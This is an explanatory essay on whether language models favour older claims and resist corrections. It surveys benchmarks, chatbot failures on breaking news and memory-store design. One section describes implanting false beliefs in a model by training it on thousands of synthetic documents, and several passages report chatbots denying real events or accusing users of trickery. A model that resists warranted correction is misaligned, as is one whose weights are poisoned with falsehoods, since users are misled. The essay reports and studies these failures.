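The full set of questions gives better evidence that age matters. Average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. The knowledge cutoff can't explain most of this drop, because the models' training text ran to 2023. Vladika and colleagues also searched for the reviews' titles in Dolma, the open collection of text they identify as OLMo's training data. Older titles appeared more often, as we would expect if copies accumulate over time.

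But they did not check whether models did better on the questions whose reviews had more copies. OLMo, the one model whose training text they could search, was one of the two that matched the new verdicts better. The questions also differ from year to year, so the recent ones may simply be harder. All eight models came out between August 2023 and January 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

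### Guidelines and the versions they replaced

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. It compares successive versions of clinical guidelines that the same organisation issued on the same topic. Its benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions. Each names a guideline and its year, and offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong alternatives, and "I don't know".

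Accuracy again fell steadily as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. But all 14 models chose the current recommendation far more often than the outdated one. GPT-5 chose the current one 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Even Llama-3.2-3B, the small model that chose outdated recommendations most often, chose them 27% of the time and current ones 54% of the time.

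The researchers then changed the year in each question to the year of the older guideline, which made the older recommendation the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the current guidelines. A model that simply favoured older claims should have scored higher on these questions.

Both results can hold because one compares accuracy on older and newer recommendations across topics, while the other compares a current recommendation with the one it replaced. Suppose one guideline from 2010 is still in force, while another from the same year was replaced in 2022. The first guideline's advice probably appears in a model's training data many more times than the 2022 advice, so the model does better on the older of the two current recommendations. On the second topic, recent text repeats the 2022 advice and may describe the 2010 advice as out of date, so the model can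 still prefer the newer version.

On this explanation, long acceptance helps a claim while people still accept it, but much of the advantage disappears once the field has replaced the claim and written about the replacement for some years. Some of the current guidelines in TempoMed-Bench date from as early as 2008, so their recommendations have had plenty of time to spread. The danger that a model will favour the older claim is greatest when the change is very recent, as with beta-blockers.

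Another, simpler reason the models did poorly on historical questions is that they often ignored the year. In a further test, Guan and colleagues asked five models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right time for fewer than 4% of the topics, and for 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. All five models stuck to the newer recommendation for every year more often than they stuck to the older one. Low accuracy on historical questions therefore doesn't show that the models have lost the old recommendations.

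GPT-5's mistakes suggest that it favours older recommendations. When it chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong ones. Part of the reason may be that an outdated recommendation often resembles the current one, so even a model that had never seen it could mistake it for the right answer.

### Answers that were old before training ended

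A model's training data can't cover changes after its knowledge cutoff, so only earlier changes can show whether it favours older claims. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates mistakes about changes before the cutoff from mistakes about changes after it. In one of its examples, a Llama 2 model with a cutoff of September 2022 answered that Thomas Tuchel would be coaching the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Its training data couldn't have shown that the right answer was Luis Enrique, but Tuchel had left in 2020, and the club had appointed two more coaches before the cutoff.

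Some models name the previous holder of an office although they can produce the newer name. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as heads of state, company chiefs and sports coaches. They tested four small open models without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. When the question gave no date, the models rated the older name as more probable in only 53% to 54% of cases. Some of the changes happened in 2024, probably too late for the models to have learned them.

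Among the cases where a model could produce the newer name if the question included a date, it still preferred the older name in 4% to 10% when the date was missing. Adding a date to the start of the question brought out the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. The researchers also copied the internal activity of a single layer from a run with a date into a run without one, which changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases. The model therefore had the newer fact available but did not use it. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the older names had appeared more often in training, but they did not count them.

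Questions about "the most recent" event produce much larger errors. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring events, such as the latest Winter Olympics. Before chatbot training, the models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time and a real but older answer 81% of the time. After chatbot training, they mostly declined to answer. The models gave older answers partly because outdated sentences stay in the training text, such as one from 2015 that correctly called Sochi the most recent host. A yearly prize also has many past winners and only one current winner, so even a model with no preference for age would usually name an older one.

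The researchers also tested whether these models continued phrases such as "In 2021 there" with "was" or "is". Across 13 models, the year at which they switched from past to present tense was, on average, within about ten months of the training cutoff. A model's choice of tense can therefore reflect the end of its training text even when its facts come from much earlier.

Age by itself does not make a fact easy to recall. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on a French quiz and found that they did best on historical and timeless questions and worst on those about the 2000s to the 2020s. It suggests that this is because encyclopedias and schoolbooks keep repeating the older facts. The gap was smaller for several of the larger models. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of what models know about rare subjects, reports that models do worse on historical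 facts that people seldom discuss online, which it calls a "forgotten past". This affects regions whose records reached the internet late or only in part. Repetition could explain both findings, since older facts have usually been repeated more.

Repetition can preserve scientific errors too. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a small OLMo 3 model confidently repeating a claim that later work had invalidated. One example can't show how often this happens.

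Computer code has the same problem. In April 2023 pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables of data, removed "append", a command programmers had used for years to add rows. Older tutorials and forum answers still recommend it, so a model that learned mainly from them may use it in a new program. The program then stops with an error, and an AI agent that runs its own code can find the mistake within seconds. Outdated code that still works is more dangerous because running it doesn't reveal the problem. For example, programmers can still use MD5, a method of scrambling data, to store passwords, but attackers have long been able to guess such passwords quickly.

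Most of these tests used small open models, partly because researchers can inspect them. The results show how a preference for older claims can arise, but not how strong it is in the leading models of late 2026.

### A model that has read almost nothing after 1930

Training a model only on old text is an extreme way to trust old sources. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

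On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. The two were similar at basic language and arithmetic and differed mainly in knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge.

The other half of the gap comes from questions that talkie's sources could in principle have answered. If old text were more reliable word for word, talkie might have been expected to win here, but the comparison is unfair to the old text because computers had to read it from scanned pages. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary scanned text as from human transcriptions of the same works, and 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. They suspect that scanning errors and differences in the subjects covered explain the remaining gap, so the result doesn't show that the old sources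 were less truthful.

Some text from after the cutoff also got into the training data, so talkie has a little information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model still described a 2026 of railways and ten-day steamship crossings from London to New York. Asked about a second world war, it answered that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it also warned of remaining tensions in Europe.

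Training a model only on old sources doesn't seem to make it an expert on the past. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, found that recent reasoning models score above 90% on its knowledge and fill-in-the-blank questions, where talkie was not especially strong. Talkie did better at writing passages that might have appeared at the time, beating GPT-4o and the other open models. The leading models are much larger and have had far more training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sources.

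Training on old text also differs from trusting claims that have lasted, because a library from 1930, like the archive of surgical articles, includes claims that people later dropped. In 1930, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, and a model that reads only their work has no way to learn that they were wrong. The web-trained twin is better placed to identify which old claims people still accept.

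### When models' answers return to the training text

Language models now write some of the text that people read and that later models learn from. If a model repeats an old claim because it was common in its training data, its answers can make the claim more common in the next model's data. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this kind of loop could entrench false beliefs.

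In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking new measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and each person then adds the AI's answer to their own evidence with weight λ₂. The people treat the AI as an independent source although it learned from them, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their updated beliefs, and the double counting repeats.

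If there are N − 1 people, one trip round the loop multiplies the weight of existing evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

When this number is 1 or less, new measurements eventually correct early mistakes and everyone approaches the truth. When it is above 1, the repeated evidence outgrows the new evidence, and the group becomes confident of a wrong value. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the number is 4. In the long run, a measurement then counts about four times as much as one made a round later, and about 1,000 times as much as one made five rounds later, even though nobody has judged the older evidence to be better.

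It is uncertain whether real AI systems pass this threshold. An AI that averaged the beliefs of 100 people would give each person's beliefs a weight of 0.01. The number in the formula would then equal λ₂, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of people's opinions counteract the loop.

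A more lifelike version of the experiment used 100 simulated people, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano, who repeatedly consulted an "authority" about a controversial topic. The authority was another copy of the same model and got its views from the group. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people were told how far to trust the authority, and they never received new evidence, the main thing that could have corrected them. The topics were also matters of opinion, such as whether population decline is good for future generations.

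For evidence from real use, the researchers analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the users' messages were on moral, political and religious subjects. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in their main measure turned downwards at each of the three switches to a newer version that they could study. When they followed the most active individual users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

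The paper calls this evidence preliminary and doesn't claim to explain the drops. Less varied messages also don't show that a false belief has become impossible to correct, and the study did not look at how old the users' ideas were. The loop is a plausible danger, but nobody has yet shown that it preserves old errors in practice.

If language models do favour older claims, a claim's survival will become weaker evidence that it is true. A model that has learned a false claim from old text can repeat it as readily as a true one. Finding the claim on thousands of new web pages would then be about equally likely whether it was true or false, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The claim would keep any support it earned before chatbots came into wide use in late 2022.

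## Whether models resist legitimate corrections

An outdated claim in a model's stored knowledge does little harm if the model drops the claim when given good evidence against it. A *legitimate update* is a change of belief that the available evidence warrants. A model can fail by rejecting a correction that the evidence warrants or by accepting one that it doesn't.

A test that measures only one of these errors can make a useless model look perfect. Suppose three models each receive 100 corrections to their answers, 50 right and 50 wrong.

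| Model | Right corrections accepted | Wrong corrections accepted | Good decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 |
| Always changes its answer | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 |
| Weighs each correction | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 85 |

If the test contained only wrong corrections, the first model would get full marks. If it contained only right ones, the second would.

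Most experiments count a correction as legitimate if it is true, because that is easier to check than whether the model has good reason to accept it. They can therefore mark a model down for a reasonable mistake, such as trusting a forged page from a normally reliable drug reference, or give it credit for luck, such as accepting a true rumour from an anonymous account.

### Denying what happened after the cutoff

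Some of the clearest cases of models wrongly resisting correction involve events after their knowledge cutoff. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only through 2024 and at first no internet connection. It refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. It accepted the year once it could look up the date. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model describing its problem as "a massive case of temporal shock".

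*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a less obvious case of the same mistake. Its author asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The summary of the model's reasoning described the material as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025, but the model still edited it, so someone who saw only the edited text might never have noticed the mistake.

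A chatbot has little reason to doubt a date after its training cutoff. Companies take months to release a model and people then use it for a year or more, so nearly every question it receives comes from after its cutoff. But a model has no clock, and the events it recalls don't all imply the same current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that a model which names PyeongChang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics implies a year between 2018 and 2021. Chatbot training brought these implied years closer to the cutoff, but even a model that placed the present exactly at its cutoff would be behind by the time anybody used it.

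On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, WIRED journalists asked the free versions of several chatbots why. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Gemini answered correctly, and that Claude first denied the event but corrected itself after a web search. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, quotes ChatGPT's explanation that people can get confused by "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". The search service Perplexity also got it wrong.

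No model could have learned about the capture in training, so the knowledge cutoff alone can't explain why some failed and others didn't. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) points out that these products can in theory give timely answers about the news, but their makers may not have optimised them for it.

Some doubt was reasonable. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that such a capture has happened since its cutoff, and a user is 20 times as likely to ask about it if it has. The question then raises the probability to about 17%. That is too low to accept the user's premise but far too high to deny it, so the model should search. The absence of the event from its training text is no evidence either way, because that text was written before the period in question.

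Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on a personal blog, describes a later denial, on 22 April 2026, in which ChatGPT insisted that Eric Adams was still mayor of New York, although Zohran Mamdani had taken office on 1 January. This is one person's anecdote, but the mistake is worse than the one about Maduro because the old answer could be doubted without any news. New York elects its mayor every four years, and Adams's term began in January 2022, so a model that knew the date could have worked out that his term had ended and that he might have a successor.

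Search fixes many of these failures when a model uses it. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026 with 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. The best scores were 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 95.0% for Grok 4 and 93.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*.

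These were multiple-choice questions about details such as exact figures, locations and named sources. Such details are usually new to a model and seldom contradict anything it has stored, and the wording of each question implies that the event happened. The high scores therefore show that chatbots can find the news, but they are weaker evidence about whether a chatbot will search when its stored knowledge makes the news look absurd.

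Chatbots don't always adopt published corrections. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published its articles about them. Multiple models gave false answers both times.

### When a document contradicts stored knowledge

Experimenters can study such conflicts more exactly by giving a model a document and controlling whether the document is right. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues altered facts in supplied texts and found that models usually answered from what they had learned in training instead. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found nearly the reverse. It asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each model answered once from stored knowledge and again with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one.

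The table covers only the cases in which exactly one of the two, the model's first answer or the document, was right.

| Model | Took the document's wrong answer over its own right one | Kept its own wrong answer against a right document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% |

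All six models were much more likely to accept a wrong correction than to reject a right one, but they didn't accept every correction. For example, the highest daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg in the reference text, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It adopted the document's figure when given a document with 30 or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document had 300 mg.

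Models also followed the document less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their first answer. The effect varied in size by subject. At its strongest, each extra 10 percentage points of probability made the model 4.5 points less likely to switch.

Wu and colleagues used this to build a simple remedy. They ranked the model's confidence separately for answers given with and without the document, then kept whichever answer ranked higher. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model took a wrong document's answer about 21% of the time, down from 61%, but kept its own wrong answer about 17% of the time, up from 4%.

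Whether that is a good trade depends on how often real documents are wrong. GPT-4o answered only 47% of the questions correctly without help. If 95% of the documents it sees are right, and its own errors are unrelated to theirs, then in conflicts where exactly one side is right, the document will be right about 96% of the time, so following it is sensible. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately included far more wrong documents than a model would normally see. The standard prompt also told the models to use the supplied text, so in some of the "errors" the models were following instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4 to use its own judgement, it followed the documents less.

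When given four more related documents, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 38% of cases, compared with 58% in the matching test with one document. It was hardly any more likely to keep its own wrong answers.

These models are now old. Zeng and colleagues found that newer models sometimes recognised that a medical guideline had changed but didn't fully work the change into their advice. ClashEval would miss this failure because its questions are short and factual, so a model only has to repeat the new figure to answer them.

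### Attachment to a first answer

A model in a conversation also has its own earlier answers in view. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded how probable it rated each option. They then asked again, this time including advice that they had invented and attributed to a second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The model could see its first answer in half of the trials, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". This experiment could not be run on people, because they would remember their first answers.

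Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Part of that gap is chance, since a model that answers a hard question twice may choose differently. But even without any advice, seeing its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it had received no new information.

The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it could see it and 31.3% when it couldn't. Simple copying doesn't explain the attachment either, because when the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one in an easy task about even numbers, it corrected the mistake in most trials.

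The same model overreacted to criticism. Kumaran and colleagues compared its changes in confidence with those that Bayes' rule required. Its confidence changed by about the right amount when advice agreed with it, but about 2.6 times as much as it should have when advice disagreed and its first answer was hidden. Suppose the model is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 1.7, which means 63% confidence. If its confidence fell 2.6 times as far, to about 37%, it would switch answers when it should still favor its first one.

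When the first answer was hidden and an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed with it, the model usually switched unless its confidence had been above 77%. In a choice between two options, such an adviser's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence for either option.

In an ordinary conversation, where a model can see what it wrote, the two faults shift its confidence in opposite directions. After opposing advice, Gemma's average confidence in its visible first answer was only about 9 points too high, because two large mistakes partly offset each other. They won't do so in every case. GPT-4o showed both faults too. OpenAI's o1-preview favored its first answers, but the researchers could not measure its confidence.

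Kumaran and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the sensitivity to criticism may come from training that rewards models for pleasing people. They doubt that this fully explains it, because such training would make models overreact to agreement as well.

### Reasoning that moves towards its starting point

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reasoning tends to strengthen a model's initial view rather than correct a hasty first answer.

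Their measure rests on a property of Bayes' rule. A reasoner who is 70% confident now, and who expects to be 80% confident after thinking it over, ought to be 80% confident already. So although careful thought may move a belief a long way, nobody should be able to predict the direction from the starting belief. In symbols, for every starting probability p,

E[later belief − starting belief | starting belief = p] = 0

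The *Martingale Score* measures departures from this. The researchers plot the change in belief against the starting belief across many questions and fit a straight line, whose slope is the score. With a slope of 0.1, the average change for beliefs that start at 80% is 5 points higher than for beliefs that start at 30%. A positive score means that beliefs tend to rise if they start high and fall if they start low, which the paper calls *belief entrenchment*.

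The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates from the forum ChangeMyView and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. A second model read the reasoning and judged how confident it sounded at each stage. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the ChangeMyView debates, which have no right answer to check against. Asking the models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with the request and 0.075 without it.

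A positive score can arise without bad reasoning. If a model starts out underconfident, reasoning should make its beliefs more extreme, which would produce a positive slope. A conclusion may also just sound more certain than an opening sentence. The best evidence of a problem comes from the forecasts, which could be checked against later events. Set-ups with scores further from zero tended to make worse predictions. At a score near zero, the models did slightly better than always answering 50%, and at 0.04 they did slightly worse.

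When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. Having to answer an opponent may stop the habit, but the debate scores also seem noisier.

The paper measures how a model handles its own thoughts, not new evidence from outside, so it can't show that entrenched models reject corrections. It does suggest that a model that dismisses a correction and then reasons about whether it was right to do so may become more committed to its mistake.

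### Changing the weights

A supplied document corrects a model for one conversation. To correct the model's stored knowledge, a developer has to train it further, which may be harder the longer the original training lasted.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this with saved copies of two OLMo models from different points in their training. Each layer of such a model contains thousands of stored vectors, which the researchers treat as its memories, and the model combines them in varying amounts as it reads. If vector i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total use in a layer, the layer's *knowledge entropy* is

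−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the model's is the sum over its layers. With four vectors in equal use, the entropy is about 1.39. If one of them takes 97% of the use and the others 1% each, it falls to 0.17. Entropy fell throughout training in both models, which means that they came to rely on fewer vectors.

The researchers then trained each saved copy on biomedical abstracts, mixed with 130 paragraphs about invented people and things, and tested how well it had learned the inventions. Copies from later in training learned less. The correlation between knowledge entropy and learning was 0.94, but any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate strongly, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers boosted the least-used half of the vectors in a fully trained model. It then learned new facts better, though still not as well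 as copies from the middle of training.

The later copies also forgot more of what they had already learned, so it would be wrong to call them stubborn. The researchers attribute this to new facts repeatedly overwriting the same few heavily used vectors. If so, a correction would be harder to teach and would damage other knowledge.

Enough training can still change what a model believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they generated 40,000 varied documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that took it for granted, and trained the model on them. One claim was that the standard oven temperature for cakes is 450°F rather than 350°F.

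The trained model used the new temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the implanted claims also survived when researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and when another model argued with it for four rounds. Letting the model reason for longer made hardly any difference. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. When the researchers only instructed a model to believe a claim, without training it, the model often gave the claim up under pressure.

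Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were usually enough for the model to start preferring the false claim. It made almost no difference whether those documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. Consistency and repetition mattered much more. A developer could use this method to correct an old medical claim, but it works just as well for teaching a falsehood. Once a falsehood is in the weights, a user with good arguments against it may be unable to correct the model.

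### Why some resistance is useful

A model that accepted every correction would believe whatever it was told last. In January 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 leading chatbots on 10 false claims spreading online. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports more encouraging results from a test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR. Popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different claims and questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether chatbots improved.

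Getting AI models to repeat a falsehood can be easy. According to OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, and ChatGPT and two Google products soon repeated them as true. Favoring older beliefs would have helped little here, because a model has no stored belief about something a journalist has just made up. The models needed to treat a claim with a single source more skeptically.

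Inertia does help when a user disputes something the model knows well. Suppose users object to 80% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. On easy questions, where the model is right 95% of the time, users will raise 4 justified objections and 9.5 mistaken ones per 100 answers, so only about 30% of objections are justified. On hard questions, where the model is right half the time, they will raise 40 justified objections and 5 mistaken ones, so about 89% are justified. Given the same objection, the model should keep its answer on an easy question and change it on a hard one.

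The calculation applies when a user objects without giving evidence, even if they repeat the objection more angrily. If the user adds a trial report, the model has something to examine. On questions about events after its training cutoff, the model's accuracy may be close to zero, so it should give up its answer readily or look the matter up.

### Does a claim's age matter?

In ClashEval, a model's confidence in its first answer predicted its resistance to correction. Gemma's confidence also predicted its resistance, as did whether the answer was its own. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false claim before training predicted how well training instilled the claim. On most of their measures, this probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims.

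None of these experiments varied a claim's age while holding its frequency and the model's confidence fixed. In real training text the three tend to go together, because older claims are usually repeated more often and models are more confident in claims that appear often. A model may resist correction of a medical belief from 1980 only because the belief appeared thousands of times in its training text. Fierro and colleagues found that models respond differently to updates of changeable and fixed facts, but this finding concerns the kind of fact, not how long people have accepted it.

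Training order itself is unlikely to give old claims an advantage. Developers usually shuffle the text, so on average a model is trained on a claim from 1950 no earlier than one from 2015.

The cake experiment shows that a model can resist correction of a belief it acquired recently. The right temperature had been in cookery books for generations and in the model's training text from the start. A single short training run replaced it with a false one, which the model then kept despite arguments against it.

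A claim's age could still affect how strongly a model resists correction, and researchers could test this with a model whose training text they can search, such as OLMo. They would pair claims that appear equally often and that the model holds with equal confidence, one in circulation since the 1950s and the other since 2010, and then give the model equally good evidence against each. If the model gave up both equally often, age would matter only through repetition and confidence. If it kept the older claims more often, the researchers would still have to check whether more of its other beliefs depended on them.

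## Using age in an AI's memory and search

Developers decide how much a claim's age counts when they build a memory store or a search tool, though nobody decides this directly inside a trained model. Some systems give older records less weight, while others give more weight to text that has survived longer.

### Older records count for less

Karhade describes two well-known systems that favour recent memories. Generative Agents (2023) used a language model to simulate a group of characters and ranked each character's memories by recency, importance and relevance. MemoryBank (2024) gave chatbots a store of past conversations and modelled forgetting on the curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured in the 1880s. A memory's strength fell over time and rose whenever the system recalled it.

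Recency is a reasonable guide to what a conversation is about, since people often refer to something they said a minute ago, but it is a worse guide to which facts are still true. Recalling a memory doesn't check whether it is still true. If an assistant looks up a user's old address every week, the address becomes one of its strongest memories, even if the user has moved.

A single rate of forgetting causes further errors when a store holds different kinds of fact. In one of Karhade's examples, a doctor asks about the current status of a patient with skin cancer. The store holds three blood pressure readings, all more than 100 days old, and a tumour mutation recorded 160 days ago. If every fact has the same 90-day shelf life, the readings score 0.22 and the mutation scores 0.08. The useless readings therefore rank above the mutation, which still matters for treatment.

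### Surviving text counts for more

*Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content* (Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2008) describes a system, known as WikiTrust, that gave every word in a Wikipedia article a trust score from 0 to 9, based largely on the revisions the word had survived.

1. New text starts with a score that depends on its author's reputation and is always below the maximum.
2. When another editor changes the article but leaves that text alone, its score rises, though never above the editor's own reputation.
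3. An editor who has raised a word's score can't raise it again until three others have done so.

Reputation also comes from survival. It grows when later editors keep a person's contributions and shrinks when they undo them.

Adler and colleagues tried this on 1,000 articles that each had at least 200 revisions. Text in the lower half of the trust scale made up 3.4% of the articles but 66% of what editors deleted in the next revision. Words with the highest trust lasted on average 4.5 times as long as words with none.

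The system measures a text's age by how many chances editors have had to reject it. Adler and colleagues decided against calendar time because text on a page that nobody edits would gain trust without anyone checking it. They also tested a version that ignored reputation and counted only revisions. In the next revision, editors deleted 17.5% of the text this version marked as low-trust, compared with 33% for the full system, so its warnings were right about half as often. Anyone could also have raised the score of their own text by repeatedly editing the page.

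But the study tested the scores only against later deletions. Adler and colleagues called truth a "poorly-defined notion" and thought having people judge it would take too much work. WikiTrust therefore predicts whether editors will keep a piece of text, and a falsehood that reputable editors overlook can earn a high score.

### Hoaxes that last

Some falsehoods do last on Wikipedia. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 articles that editors had deleted as hoaxes. One article, about a war called the Bicholim conflict that never happened, held "good article" status for about five years before someone exposed it in 2012. Another invented an Aboriginal god, Jar'Edo Wens, whom at least one nonfiction book listed as real.

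Editors check new articles soon after they appear, and they flagged 92% of these hoaxes within a day of that check. Only about 1% lasted more than a year. But a hoax that survived the first day had a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. These chances kept improving the longer a hoax survived, so the hoaxes showed a Lindy effect even though they were all false.

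The likelihood ratio of survival also depends on how often genuine articles survive. If 90% of genuine articles that survive the first day last another year, compared with 18% of hoaxes, lasting that year multiplies the odds that an article is genuine by 5. That would be good evidence, but the 18% covers only hoaxes that somebody eventually caught. Suppose that for every 100 caught hoaxes, another 10 are still online. About 18 of the 110 then survive the first day, and between 11 and 12 of those, or 64%, last another year. The ratio falls from 5 to 1.4. Kumar and colleagues did find some undiscovered hoaxes by running a hoax-detecting program on Wikipedia's history.

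Having many readers didn't reliably expose a hoax. Hoaxes that lasted longer tended to get slightly fewer views per day, but 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views before editors flagged them. Most readers were probably not checking. Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax beside a genuine article and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. People chose correctly 66% of the time, while the program scored 86% on the same pairs. The program used evidence that a reader of the page doesn't see, such as the creator's editing history and how often other articles had mentioned the subject before the page existed.

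### Karhade's survival curves

In a study from April 2026, Karhade tries to learn from data how long each kind of fact lasts. The study counts supersessions, in which a new value is meaningfully different from the old one. To detect them, a program turns each value into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between the two. A small distance counts as a confirmation and a large one as a supersession.

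The method then groups kinds of fact by how often new observations arrive and how much the values change. Within each group, it fits a Weibull curve to the lifetimes. Under this curve, the chance that a fact lasts at least t days is

S(t) = e^(−(t/τ)^κ)

where τ is the scale, the age by which 63% of facts have been replaced, and κ is the shape. A fact that is still current when the data end counts as having lasted at least that long. Leaving such facts out would remove many of the most durable ones and make lifetimes look too short.

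To find the chance that a fact which has already lasted a days will last d more, we divide S(a + d) by S(a). With a scale of 100 days and a shape of 0.5, a new fact has a chance of e^(−1), or 37%, of lasting 100 days. For a fact that has already lasted 400 days, the chance of lasting another 100 is

e^(−√5) / e^(−√4) = e^(−0.236) = 79%

The table shows how much the answer depends on the shape.

| Shape | New fact lasts 100 more days | 400-day-old fact lasts 100 more days |
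|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 79% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 4% |

The 79% applies only if we know that the fact is still current at 400 days. If nobody has checked it since the day it was recorded, the chance that it is still current by then is e^(−2), or 14%. So both design assumptions can be right about the same fact, because confidence in a record falls with the time since it was last confirmed but can rise with how long the fact had already lasted at that point.

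The score Karhade uses to rank records in a search captures only part of this. It multiplies a record's relevance by S(t), where t is the time since the record was made, so an older record scores lower than an equally relevant newer one, whatever the shape. A shape below 1 makes the score fall more slowly for very old records but never makes it rise.

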